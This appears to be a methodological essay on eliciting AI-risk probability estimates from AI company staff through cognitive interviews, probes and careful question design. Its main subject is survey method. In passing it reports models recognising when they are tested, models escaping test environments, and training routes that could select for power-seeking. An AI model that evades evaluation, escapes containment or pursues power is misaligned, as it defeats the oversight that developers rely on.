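# Using Cognitive Interviews and Follow-Up Questions to Elicit Risk Estimates from AI Company Staff

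## What the interviews are meant to find out

Cognitive interviewing is a method from survey research. A researcher gives someone a draft question, asks how they understood it and how they reached their answer, and uses the replies to find faults in the question. Interviewers also use probes, which are follow-up questions about an answer just given. Both techniques can help with a difficulty in AI policy: some of the people who build the most capable AI models state how dangerous they think those models could become, a few of them do so as a probability, and outsiders can seldom tell what the probability means. (The police "cognitive interview", which helps witnesses remember an event, is a different technique.)

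The difficulty became widely visible in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post on X as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within a day, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that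 AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, but he did not give a probability.

Journalists complained about the lack of detail. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted examples that the public and regulators could act on. Part of the problem was that readers took Coxon's argument to be broader than it was. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but never called it fake.

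### What a bare number leaves out

Hubinger named an event and a period, which most people don't. Other well-known figures answer different questions, though this is easy to miss unless someone writes down what each speaker was talking about. Neel Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story of 29 September on video testimonials by AI company staff. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's figure is in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's is in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

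| Speaker | Event | Period | Stated condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | next decade | none | above 10% |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | AI leads to human extinction | none reported | none | at least 10% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | next 20 years | none | 10% |
| Amodei, Anthropic | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | none | 25% |
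| Clark, Anthropic | an AI model fully trains its successor | by the end of 2028 | none | 60% or more |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | within a year | no slowing down | 1 in 3 |

An average of that last column would be meaningless. Even the rows about extinction may cover different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates two broad routes to catastrophe: people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Manx Radio reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low and worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. That suggests he had loss of control in mind, but it's unclear whether his 10% also includes a pandemic that someone starts with an AI's help.

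People's estimates can differ considerably after a small change in the event they are asked about. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so nobody can consistently rate it as more likely. Either the wording affected the answers or different people answered the two questions.

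Descriptions of risk without a number are even vaguer. In September, Christiano wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His one-in-three estimate came two months later and concerns a different event, the arrival of a sufficiently powerful system, so it can't be used to work out what he meant by "meaningful". NDTV reported that Clark, in the same month as his 60% estimate, told an Oxford audience that AI had a "non-zero chance" of killing everyone, which could mean a chance of one in a million or 90%.

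Reasons are the larger omission. Hubinger is unusual in having published his. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay he adapted in late 2025 from an internal Anthropic document, returns to three ways in which AI systems could acquire bad goals, each with a probability he had given at the start of 2024:

- Scaling up pretrained models produces misalignment without any further training. He gave this a 5–10% chance of being a catastrophic problem.
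- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, accidentally selects for a misaligned persona: 10–15%.
- Heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, selects for agents that seek resources and power: 20–25%.

By late 2025 he had lowered the first to 1–5%, because much larger pretrained models still behaved as text predictors and had not become agents with their own goals.

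The essay gives no total, which would depend on how the routes relate. On the 2024 figures, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is 20–25% if the less likely routes go wrong only when the most likely one does, about 32–43% if the three are independent, and 35–50% if no two can happen together. All of these ranges are consistent with "above 10%", because a catastrophic problem might not kill everyone, the three figures have no ten-year limit, and "above 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. An interviewer could probably clear up most of this in a few minutes by asking Hubinger which routes he had in mind and how he gets from a catastrophic problem to extinction.

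His revision also shows how much one body of evidence moved him, which nobody could work out from the September post. People who give the same estimate can differ sharply in how much the same evidence would change it. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models have become so good at recognising when people are watching that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave unwatched. Someone who believes this should hardly lower their estimate when a model passes a safety test, while a colleague who starts from the same number but trusts the tests might halve it.

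Low estimates also need follow-up questions, because people can reach them for different reasons. A person who answers "one in ten thousand by 2035" may expect no human-level AI by then, may expect it but think it will stay under control, or may think that an AI could seize power and leave people alive.

### Degrees of belief, and when they are any good

There is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, so a probability of one is a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% finds the event about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Many people doubt that such numbers should be called probabilities, and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, asks AI company staff to stop publishing them. Speakers also may not always mean the number as a degree of belief. Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for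 enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. One way to find out what speakers mean is to ask whether 3% or 30% would have done just as well.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Suppose an engineer gives each of 100 events a 10% chance. If about ten occur, the engineer is well calibrated at 10%; if 30 occur, the engineer greatly underestimated their probability. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not a single one, and a small set gives little evidence of it. Even if a perfectly calibrated person gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none will happen.

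A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose ten of 100 possible events will occur. One forecaster knows only that overall rate and answers 10% every time. A second gives 40% to 20 of the events, of which eight occur, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which two occur. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguishes the more likely events from the less likely ones.

### Asking for a probability

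Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists when data are lacking. A facilitator typically agrees on a definition of the event with the expert, goes through the evidence, asks for a number in a set form and challenges it before recording it. Hubinger's post involved none of these steps, since nobody had asked him a defined question. A survey can at least include the definitions. In one survey, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 listed risks, with results over a five-year period, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

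An interviewer can use probes such as "What did you count as extinction?" to check how the respondent understood the question, and "Why 10% and not 2%?" to learn the reasoning behind the answer. That reasoning may be useful even when the estimate is poor. AI Impacts summarised an interview with the researcher Jacob Hilton as a numbered list of claims, including that he saw no empirical evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time and that he found it easy to imagine more training data mitigating their failures to generalise. Readers can compare each claim with how later models behaved, which they can't do with a percentage alone.

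A long, thoughtful reply does not show that the probability at the end of it is sound. A probe may lengthen an answer without adding a reason, or draw out a good reason without making the probability better calibrated. Response richness, whether assessed by length, number of themes or coders' ratings, measures only how much an answer contains.

The person asking can also change the answer. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect, and it can occur when software asks the questions too. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, the same person would give a reporter and a friend different estimates. Hinton may be an example, though not a clear one. He gave his 10% as the figure he would use if he were advising governments. Bensinger and colleagues also record that he put "the existential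 threat" above 50% in a question-and-answer session in April 2024. The audiences differed, but he may also have had different events in mind.

### Why staff, and why with care

AI company staff work with models that the public has not seen. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model, Nolan writes. Staff also see how models behave from day to day. Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models which know someone is testing them are "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Staff also know something of the safeguards. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, after models from both companies broke out of test environments that summer.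 Employees are better placed than almost anyone to say whether these additions work. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which was more reassuring than his post, though he feared that the race would lead it to skip steps in oversight.

AI company staff don't know everything that happens at their own companies. In September Anthropic announced that it had identified a security incident dating from January, so many of its staff may have gone months without knowing about it. An insider's estimate may also contain no inside information. Forlini quotes a journalist who observed that Coxon had revealed nothing non-public. An interviewer can ask staff whether they would give the same estimate if they knew only what outsiders know, and they can answer yes or no without disclosing secrets.

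Staff also have motives that may affect their estimates. They depend on their employer for pay and standing. According to The Jerusalem Post, employees said in video testimonials collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, to which Nanda contributed, that AI labs celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Many staff also hold shares. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers an estimate. Critics suspect the companies of advertising danger to make their products look powerful, but a shareholder might equally play it down for fear of regulation. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which removes one motive, but he still held equity in OpenAI.

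Self-selection is harder to correct for. Marks says he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes, and someone who thought that chance negligible would have less reason to take the job. People who find the risk intolerable may leave, as Coxon did, and so drop out of any survey of current staff. Staff who volunteer their views are also self-selected. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but we can't infer from it what their colleagues who did not sign believe. Marks's remark that senior employees worry more is only his impression so far, and interviews with a properly drawn sample could test it.

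### Three kinds of estimate

How much an interviewer can learn from a number depends on whether anyone will ever be able to check it.

Near-term estimates are about whether something will happen soon, such as a model inside the company passing a named test within three months. Each person can answer a dozen of these questions, and the outcomes will be known while the study is still running. These estimates have their own problems, because an engineer may already know the result or may be the one who brings it about.

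Medium-term estimates cover one to several years and often carry a condition. Researchers can score Clark's 60% at the end of 2028, provided that someone has settled beforehand what "fully" training a successor means and whether it still counts if a human approves the training run. Christiano's one in three applies only if nobody slows down. If the companies do slow down, his estimate will be neither right nor wrong, and a researcher who recorded it without the condition would score him unfairly.

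Estimates of extinction risk can't be usefully checked against outcomes, because nobody will be left to check them if extinction happens, and the survivors learn very little if it doesn't. Suppose an observer thinks two colleagues are equally likely to be right, one who puts the risk over the coming decade at 10% and another who puts it at 1%. After ten years without extinction, the observer should still give the first colleague about a 48% chance of being right. Most of the value of such estimates therefore lies in the reasons behind them, along with whatever the same person's record on nearer-term questions can add.

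The researcher first drafts a risk question with a defined event, period and condition, and tries it on a few people to learn what they take it to mean. The researcher then recruits staff on terms that keep their answers confidential from their employer and the public. In the interview, the researcher chooses which answers to probe, asks for reasons, and records a probability with a range around it. Someone has to decide whether a person, a written form or an LLM interviewer (a large language model that asks the questions and writes the probes) should conduct the interview. Anthropic has put follow-up questions to its own staff after a survey, which offers a precedent to study. The researcher later scores the estimates whose outcomes become known, and tests the whole procedure against a simpler one to see whether the extra questions improved the answers or only made them longer.

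## Testing what staff take a risk question to mean

Cognitive interviewers work from a model of what a person does between hearing a question and answering it. The survey methodologist Roger Tourangeau divided this process into four stages in 1984, and *Cognitive Interviewing* (Willis, 1999) teaches interviewers to look for faults at each stage. Suppose an engineer at an AI company hears the question "How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035?"

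- Comprehension: the engineer works out what the question is about, including what "catastrophe" and "cause" cover.
- Retrieval: they call to mind something to answer it with, perhaps a worrying test result, a colleague's argument or a figure they gave at dinner last month.
- Judgement: they turn this material into a belief. Willis also places here the decisions about how hard to think and whether to tell the truth.
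- Response: they fit the belief to the form of answer on offer, such as a percentage or a box marked "5–20%".

A fault at any stage can produce a number that looks normal. An engineer who counts a week-long power cut as a catastrophe may answer 60%, and a colleague who has extinction in mind may answer 2%, even though they agree on how likely each event is. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, an organiser's account of a survey of AI safety and governance researchers, calls such failures "silent" because the organisers can average answers to different questions without realising it.

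### Thinking aloud and probing

In a think-aloud, the respondent says what they are thinking as they answer. The interviewer reads out the question and then says little, except to ask what the respondent is thinking when they go quiet. Most people need a warm-up, and Willis suggests having them practice by thinking aloud as they count the windows in their home. The method works best with articulate people who know the subject, so it should suit AI researchers. It also gives the interviewer few chances to influence their answers. But respondents tend to go off topic, so an interviewer gets through few questions in an hour, and some people answer without explaining their thinking. Thinking aloud may also make people work harder on a question than they would when filling in a form.

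Verbal probing gives the interviewer more control. After the respondent answers, the interviewer asks what a term meant to them, how they arrived at the answer or how sure they are, or has them repeat the question in their own words. The purpose here is to find faults in the question, though interviewers can also use probes to enrich an answer. A careless probe can lead the respondent to an answer, as "Were you thinking only of extinction?" does by suggesting one reading. It's better to offer every plausible reading: "Were you thinking of extinction, of many deaths short of that, of people losing power without dying, or of something else?"

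Interviewers can probe straight after each answer or wait until the respondent has finished the questionnaire. Most probe straight away, because people forget what they were thinking and may then make up an explanation. But discussing what "catastrophe" means will affect how the respondent hears the next question. Willis recommends waiting when the questionnaire is nearly final or when people will fill it in by themselves.

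Probes can also be scripted or improvised. A script keeps interviewers consistent and helps inexperienced ones, but it covers only the problems someone predicted. Willis finds that the most productive probes often arise during the interview, and he favours using both kinds.

Neither technique can recover thoughts that the respondent was never aware of. Conrad, Blair and Tracy illustrate this in *Verbal Reports Are Data!* with a visitor lost in Paris, who can describe finding the Eiffel Tower on a map and planning a route from there to the Louvre but can't describe how they recognised the tower. Many AI researchers have a stock probability of doom. Someone who recalls "10%" automatically has no reasoning from the interview to report, and pressing them for more encourages them to invent an explanation. An interviewer would probably do better to ask when they settled on the figure and what event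 it referred to.

Thinking aloud can also change how well people perform a task. Conrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made people less accurate at mental arithmetic and more accurate at a gambling task. This effect could make a good question look faulty or hide a real fault.

### Rounds of testing and repair

Willis describes a cycle in which interviewers test the draft questions on five to ten people, write up each interview, meet to compare notes and revise the questions, and then start again with new people. Early rounds deal mainly with concepts and later ones with wording. Each interview should last about an hour, but takes at least three hours in total with preparation and writing up.

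One of his examples has the same kind of fault as many AI questions. Interviewers for a health survey tested "How long has (name) used the (cane, wheelchair, walker...)?" on people whose use had been intermittent. Nobody had trouble understanding the words, but someone who first used a cane in 1960 and then used it for two five-year spells could answer 30 years or ten. The interviewers had to ask the survey's sponsor what it wanted to know, which was how long ago the person first used the device.

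The original question also led office workers who did little or no heavy work to claim one to four hours a day of it, apparently because "none" made them look unfit. The revised version first asks whether the job requires any heavy work, and a later field experiment supported the change. Staff on a safety team may be similarly reluctant to answer 0% if it makes their work look pointless. An interviewer could first ask whether they consider the event a realistic possibility, and make clear that "no" is a respectable answer.

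Some questions cannot be fixed. When interviewers asked people for their main reason for not testing their homes for radon gas, those who had never thought about testing tried to come up with a respectable reason. The sponsor agreed to drop the question.

When a tester proposes a change to a question, that is good evidence that something is wrong with the question, but weaker evidence that the change would fix it. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* reports that the organisers of that survey of AI safety and governance researchers held about ten calls in which someone completed the draft while thinking aloud. Several times, they made a change that one tester had proposed, and the next tester asked for the old version back. One such disagreement was over whether the survey's risk scenarios should be mutually exclusive.

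To compare faults across interviews, analysts need a common set of codes. Conrad and colleagues sort them by type and by the stage at which they start. In a question about AI risk, the four types might look like this:

- Lexical faults concern the meaning of words, such as "catastrophe".
- Logical faults concern connections and assumptions. A respondent may not know how to treat the "or" in "extinction or disempowerment", or may reject the assumption that anyone will build human-level AI.
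- Temporal faults concern the period, such as "in the future".
- Computational faults concern memory and mental arithmetic, as when a respondent has to add up the chances of several overlapping routes to disaster.

It matters at which stage of answering a problem starts, because it may only show up at a later stage. A researcher who struggles to give a number may have taken the question to cover every conceivable harm from AI. Clarifying which event the question covers would then help them more than an easier response scale.

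### How far analysts agree

All this assumes that two people who listen to the same interview will notice the same problems, and Conrad and Blair found in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* that they often don't. Eight interviewers each conducted five interviews, using a questionnaire of 49 questions on subjects such as health care and nutrition. Four were experienced and probed as they normally would. Conrad and Blair trained the other four, who were more junior, to probe only when a respondent showed signs of trouble, such as a long silence or a changed answer. Four coders then listened to all 40 recordings and judged whether each answer revealed a problem.

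Conrad and Blair measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Average kappa between interviewers and coders on whether there was a problem at all was only 0.31. Suppose two listeners each flag 20 of 100 answers. By chance alone they would agree on 68, mostly answers that neither flagged. With a kappa of 0.31, they would agree on about 78, but only about nine of the 20 answers flagged by one listener would also be flagged by the other.

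The number of faults found therefore depends heavily on how many analysts must agree. At least one of the four coders saw a problem in 0.42 answers per question, or about 21 in an interview of 49 questions. At least two coders agreed on about four of these, and at least three on about one. All four agreed on a problem roughly once in every five interviews. Conrad and colleagues had earlier reported much better agreement, with kappa around 0.7, among junior staff who applied similar codes to parts of interviews. But many parts of those interviews were uncodable, and the figure of 0.31 measures agreement on the more basic judgement of whether a problem exists.

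Restricting the probes helped somewhat. Kappa was 0.38 for the interviewers who waited for signs of trouble and 0.24 for those who probed freely. The free probers asked 4.2 times as many probes and reported 1.5 times as many problems. More than a third of their probes were about the meaning of terms that the respondent had shown no sign of misunderstanding, compared with 5% for the restricted group. The two groups also differed in experience and education, so the restriction may not account for all of the difference between them. Nobody knew which problems were real, so the extra ones the free probers reported could have been real too.

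Blair and Conrad (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, give better evidence that probing can produce false alarms. When interviewers probed beyond what respondents had told them, they tended to see problems where most independent judges saw none. Similarly, an AI researcher might understand "loss of control" well enough to make a sensible estimate but still give a muddled definition when asked for one. However, the judges reached fairly consistent conclusions when they looked across all the interviews instead of at single answers.

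Interviewers should probe AI company staff even when they don't hesitate, because the most damaging misreadings of a risk question don't make people hesitate. An engineer who is sure that "catastrophe" means extinction will answer without a pause. A reasonable compromise is to script one probe for each important term and then ask, "If I told you that the question also covers a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, would your number change?" If it wouldn't, the ambiguity doesn't affect that respondent's estimate, and the analyst needn't record a fault. Two analysts should also code each recording separately before they compare notes.

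### The same risk in different words

AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers shows why such testing is worthwhile. Katja Grace first ran the survey in 2016 and has repeated it several times since 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives three versions of its main extinction question. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the time period.

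| Cause in the question | Period in the question | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | the next 100 years | 5% |

The version with the narrower cause had the higher median, as it did in 2022. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average. The gap also persisted when the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The wording is therefore the most likely explanation. Perhaps a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The shift in opinion may have been small, because people favour round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them change their answers.

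Adding a limit of 100 years did not change the median. AI Impacts takes the similar results across versions as a sign that the finding is robust, and they do make it hard to attribute the headline 5% to one odd phrase. But the medians would also match if many respondents ignored the time limit and gave a ready-made number, or if they expected any extinction to come within a century. An interviewer could distinguish these possibilities by asking people whether and how the 100-year limit affected their answers.

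People who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. AI Impacts reasonably uses this to show that worried respondents did not drive the result. But it also means that many respondents were probably forming a view on the spot, as the householders did with radon.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the whole survey and declined an invitation to take it after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that the framing promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, and that some questions made respondents assume that a machine able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. He would have preferred a careful analysis of the risks. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning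 researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey's questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism.

The complaint about assumptions is strongest when a reader ignores the condition attached to a result. A probability that assumes human-level AI isn't a forecast for someone who doubts that such AI will arrive. However, none of the three versions in the table contains that assumption. It is harder to settle whether merely asking about extinction makes people rate it as more likely. Grace replies that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the same survey, half the respondents saw a question about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. Van Erven's complaint would be easier to address in an interview, because the interviewer can ask respondents which mechanism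 they had in mind.

The effect of a question's wording is hard to measure when other things change at the same time. In a later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they offered seven ranges instead of a blank space for a number. The lowest range, "Under 5%", covered both 4% and one in a million. Before the talk, the median among 89 people was in the 40–60% range. Kestin and Soares list several possible causes for the gap between this and the researchers' 5%, including the self-selected audience, the added assumption, the ranges and the two years or more between the surveys. They could have measured the effect of the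 new wording by giving half the audience the original.

The answer format might matter more than any of this. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which people saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before giving their estimates as "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey, partly because anyone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

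### Worry and probability

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) share Dietterich's dislike of the AI Impacts framing. They instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 answered in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

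This 3% is a share of respondents, while the 5% from AI Impacts is the median respondent's probability, so the two aren't directly comparable. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation, because misinformation is already happening. A colleague who puts extinction at 0.5% may name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. Only the colleague counts towards the 3%, although the first person's estimate is 20 times higher. The word "worries" leaves each respondent to decide how much weight to give to likelihood, severity, closeness in time and recent events at work.

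*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts by MIT and the University of Queensland, found a similar mismatch between worry and risk. Respondents chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks and also rated the severity of risks within their own expertise. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. The gap may exist partly because the experts could choose concerns outside their fields.

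Still, the two survey results are hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed the 5% figure and ranked their worries by expected deaths would name extinction ahead of almost anything else. So either few researchers rank their worries this way, or many don't hold their 5% very firmly. An interviewer could find out which by asking the same person both questions.

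The 3% also depends on how the analysts drew their categories. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she was the main coder and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. "Alignment and control" had its own code, with 4.0% of responses, as did advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Combining all of these with existential risk (3.4%) would give at most 12%. That total would include some answers that aren't about existential risk, such as one under alignment about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests. It could also miss some that are, since a fear that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic might well have been coded as malicious use. Respondents answered on a written form, so no interviewer could follow up by asking, "What is the worst outcome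 you have in mind?"

The answers are also poor evidence of what AI company staff believe today, because they date from June and July 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now, and 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

### Thresholds and conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much a precise definition can matter. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely an AI-related global catastrophe was, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

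| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the estimate is five times higher for 2050 and 2100, and about 12 times higher for 2030. The severity of the event affects the estimate even more. The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Somebody who asked these experts about "a disaster caused by AI" could get an answer of 1% or 62%, depending on how severe a disaster they took the question to mean.

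Conditions also separate disagreement about how likely a condition is from disagreement about the risk under that condition. Suppose two engineers both accept the panel's 2050 figures and, for simplicity, believe that progress will be either slow or rapid. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%. Their overall estimates are 1.8% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%) and 4.2% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1%). The engineers differ only about the speed of progress, but someone who saw only their overall estimates could easily conclude that the second has less faith in safety research.

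Even these careful definitions could be interpreted in different ways. Experts who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered the non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. Some of this disagreement is about the future, but some may be about what "AI-related" means.

### Which of these surveys had been tested

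AI Impacts tested its questions by having people take the draft survey while talking aloud about what they thought the questions meant and how they would answer, which amounts to a cognitive interview. The FAQ doesn't give the number of interviews or the faults they revealed, so it's hard to judge how thorough they were. The interviews didn't remove every ambiguity. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment. She chose the broad wording deliberately, to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone.

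A commenter on *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* pointed out that the ten or so calls for the survey of safety and governance researchers were also cognitive interviews. The survey still had problems. Several respondents noted that its five risk scenarios overlapped. Others rejected or misunderstood a distinction between "general" and "specific" arguments for working on AI risk, and the organisers could draw no clear conclusions about motives. The article recommends a greater mix of open and specific questions, and suggests that interviews might have been better from the start for such a small population.

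O'Donovan and colleagues don't describe any cognitive interviews. They took some of their other questions from surveys of the British public, and they warn that respondents will have understood terms in different ways. Kestin and Soares don't describe cognitive interviews either, nor does the Forecasting Research Institute in its account of the June results. The institute does collect written reasons, which can reveal a misreading, but only once it is too late to reword the question.

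### Repairing one question

The draft question "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" has faults at almost every stage, and an interviewer could expose them with five probes. The replies in the table are invented, but each reflects a reasonable reading of the question.

| Probe | Replies that would lead to different numbers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| What is the least serious event you would have counted? | A $100 billion cyberattack; a tenth of humanity dead; everyone dead | Set a threshold of deaths |
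| Who or what did you picture bringing it about? | An AI that escapes control; a terrorist with an AI's help; an accident with automated weapons | List which causes count |
| What stretch of time did you have in mind? | Until the next model; until 2035; all of the future | Give a first and last date |
| What did you assume about AI progress and about laws? | Progress stalls; progress continues without regulation; governments step in | State the pace and say how to treat laws |
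| You answered "fairly unlikely". What number goes with that? | 0.1%; 5%; 30% | Ask for a percentage |

After one round, the question might look like this:

> Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI can do both mental and physical work at least as well as the best humans. What is the probability, as a percentage, that at some point from 2031 to 2050 more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, in events that would not have killed so many people without AI? Include misuse and accidents as well as AI that acts against its developers' wishes. Allow for any laws and safeguards you expect.

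The interviewer should then ask the same question assuming that AI can't do this by the end of 2030, and ask how likely it is that AI can. The three answers imply an overall estimate. For example, a respondent who gives 8% if AI reaches that level, 1% if it doesn't and a 30% chance that it does implies an overall estimate of 3.1% (0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 1%). If they separately give 10% as their overall estimate, they need to reconsider at least one of the four numbers.

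The new wording needs testing as much as the old one. "At least as well as the best humans" could refer to performance in a demonstration or in everyday use. "Drop-in replacement" was similarly ambiguous in Anthropic's survey of its own staff. "Without AI" may be meaningless to someone who expects AI to run every hospital and army by 2045. The question also leaves out a future in which people lose all power but stay alive. AI Impacts combined that outcome with extinction in one question, using "or", but a separate question would show how much probability respondents assign to each.

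Adding definitions won't always help. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, one person says they changed their answer to 4% because of a definitional note, which also made the question seem a bit weird to them. They thought that ten thousand researchers with 200 years for technical AI safety would also work on moral philosophy and governance. A clause is worth keeping if it changes people's numbers by removing a misreading, and the interviewer can check this by asking for an estimate with and without the clause.

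Small rounds of interviews miss uncommon misreadings. If one in five staff would misread the question, six interviews have about a 26% chance (0.8^6) of including none of them, while 18 interviews have only a 2% chance. A misreading that affects one person in 20 has a 40% chance of not appearing in any of the 18. The best testers come from the group the researcher wants to survey, but few people work on safety at any one AI company, so it makes sense to use former employees and outside safety researchers in the early rounds and save current staff for the last.

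## Recruiting AI company staff and protecting what they say

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers in 2025 and interviewed 25, or about one in seven. Seven of the 25 worked at a leading AI company, which for this study meant Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Four had left such a company, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

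Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences. The remaining ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The researchers sensibly asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. But all these routes favour people with an interest in the subject, so an engineer who maintains training servers and never thinks about intelligence explosions had little chance of being invited.

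The interviews lasted 40–60 minutes. The interviewer asked 14 core questions about how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were, but did not ask for a probability in any of them. The interviewer also defined key terms when they first came up, asked follow-up questions when an answer needed clarifying, and often asked what evidence would change the participant's mind.

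Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path from today's models to ones that automate AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers also said they regularly discussed the subject at work, with encouragement from their leaders, whereas one academic said that raising it at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics may therefore understate their worries to fit in, and company researchers may overstate theirs for the same reason.

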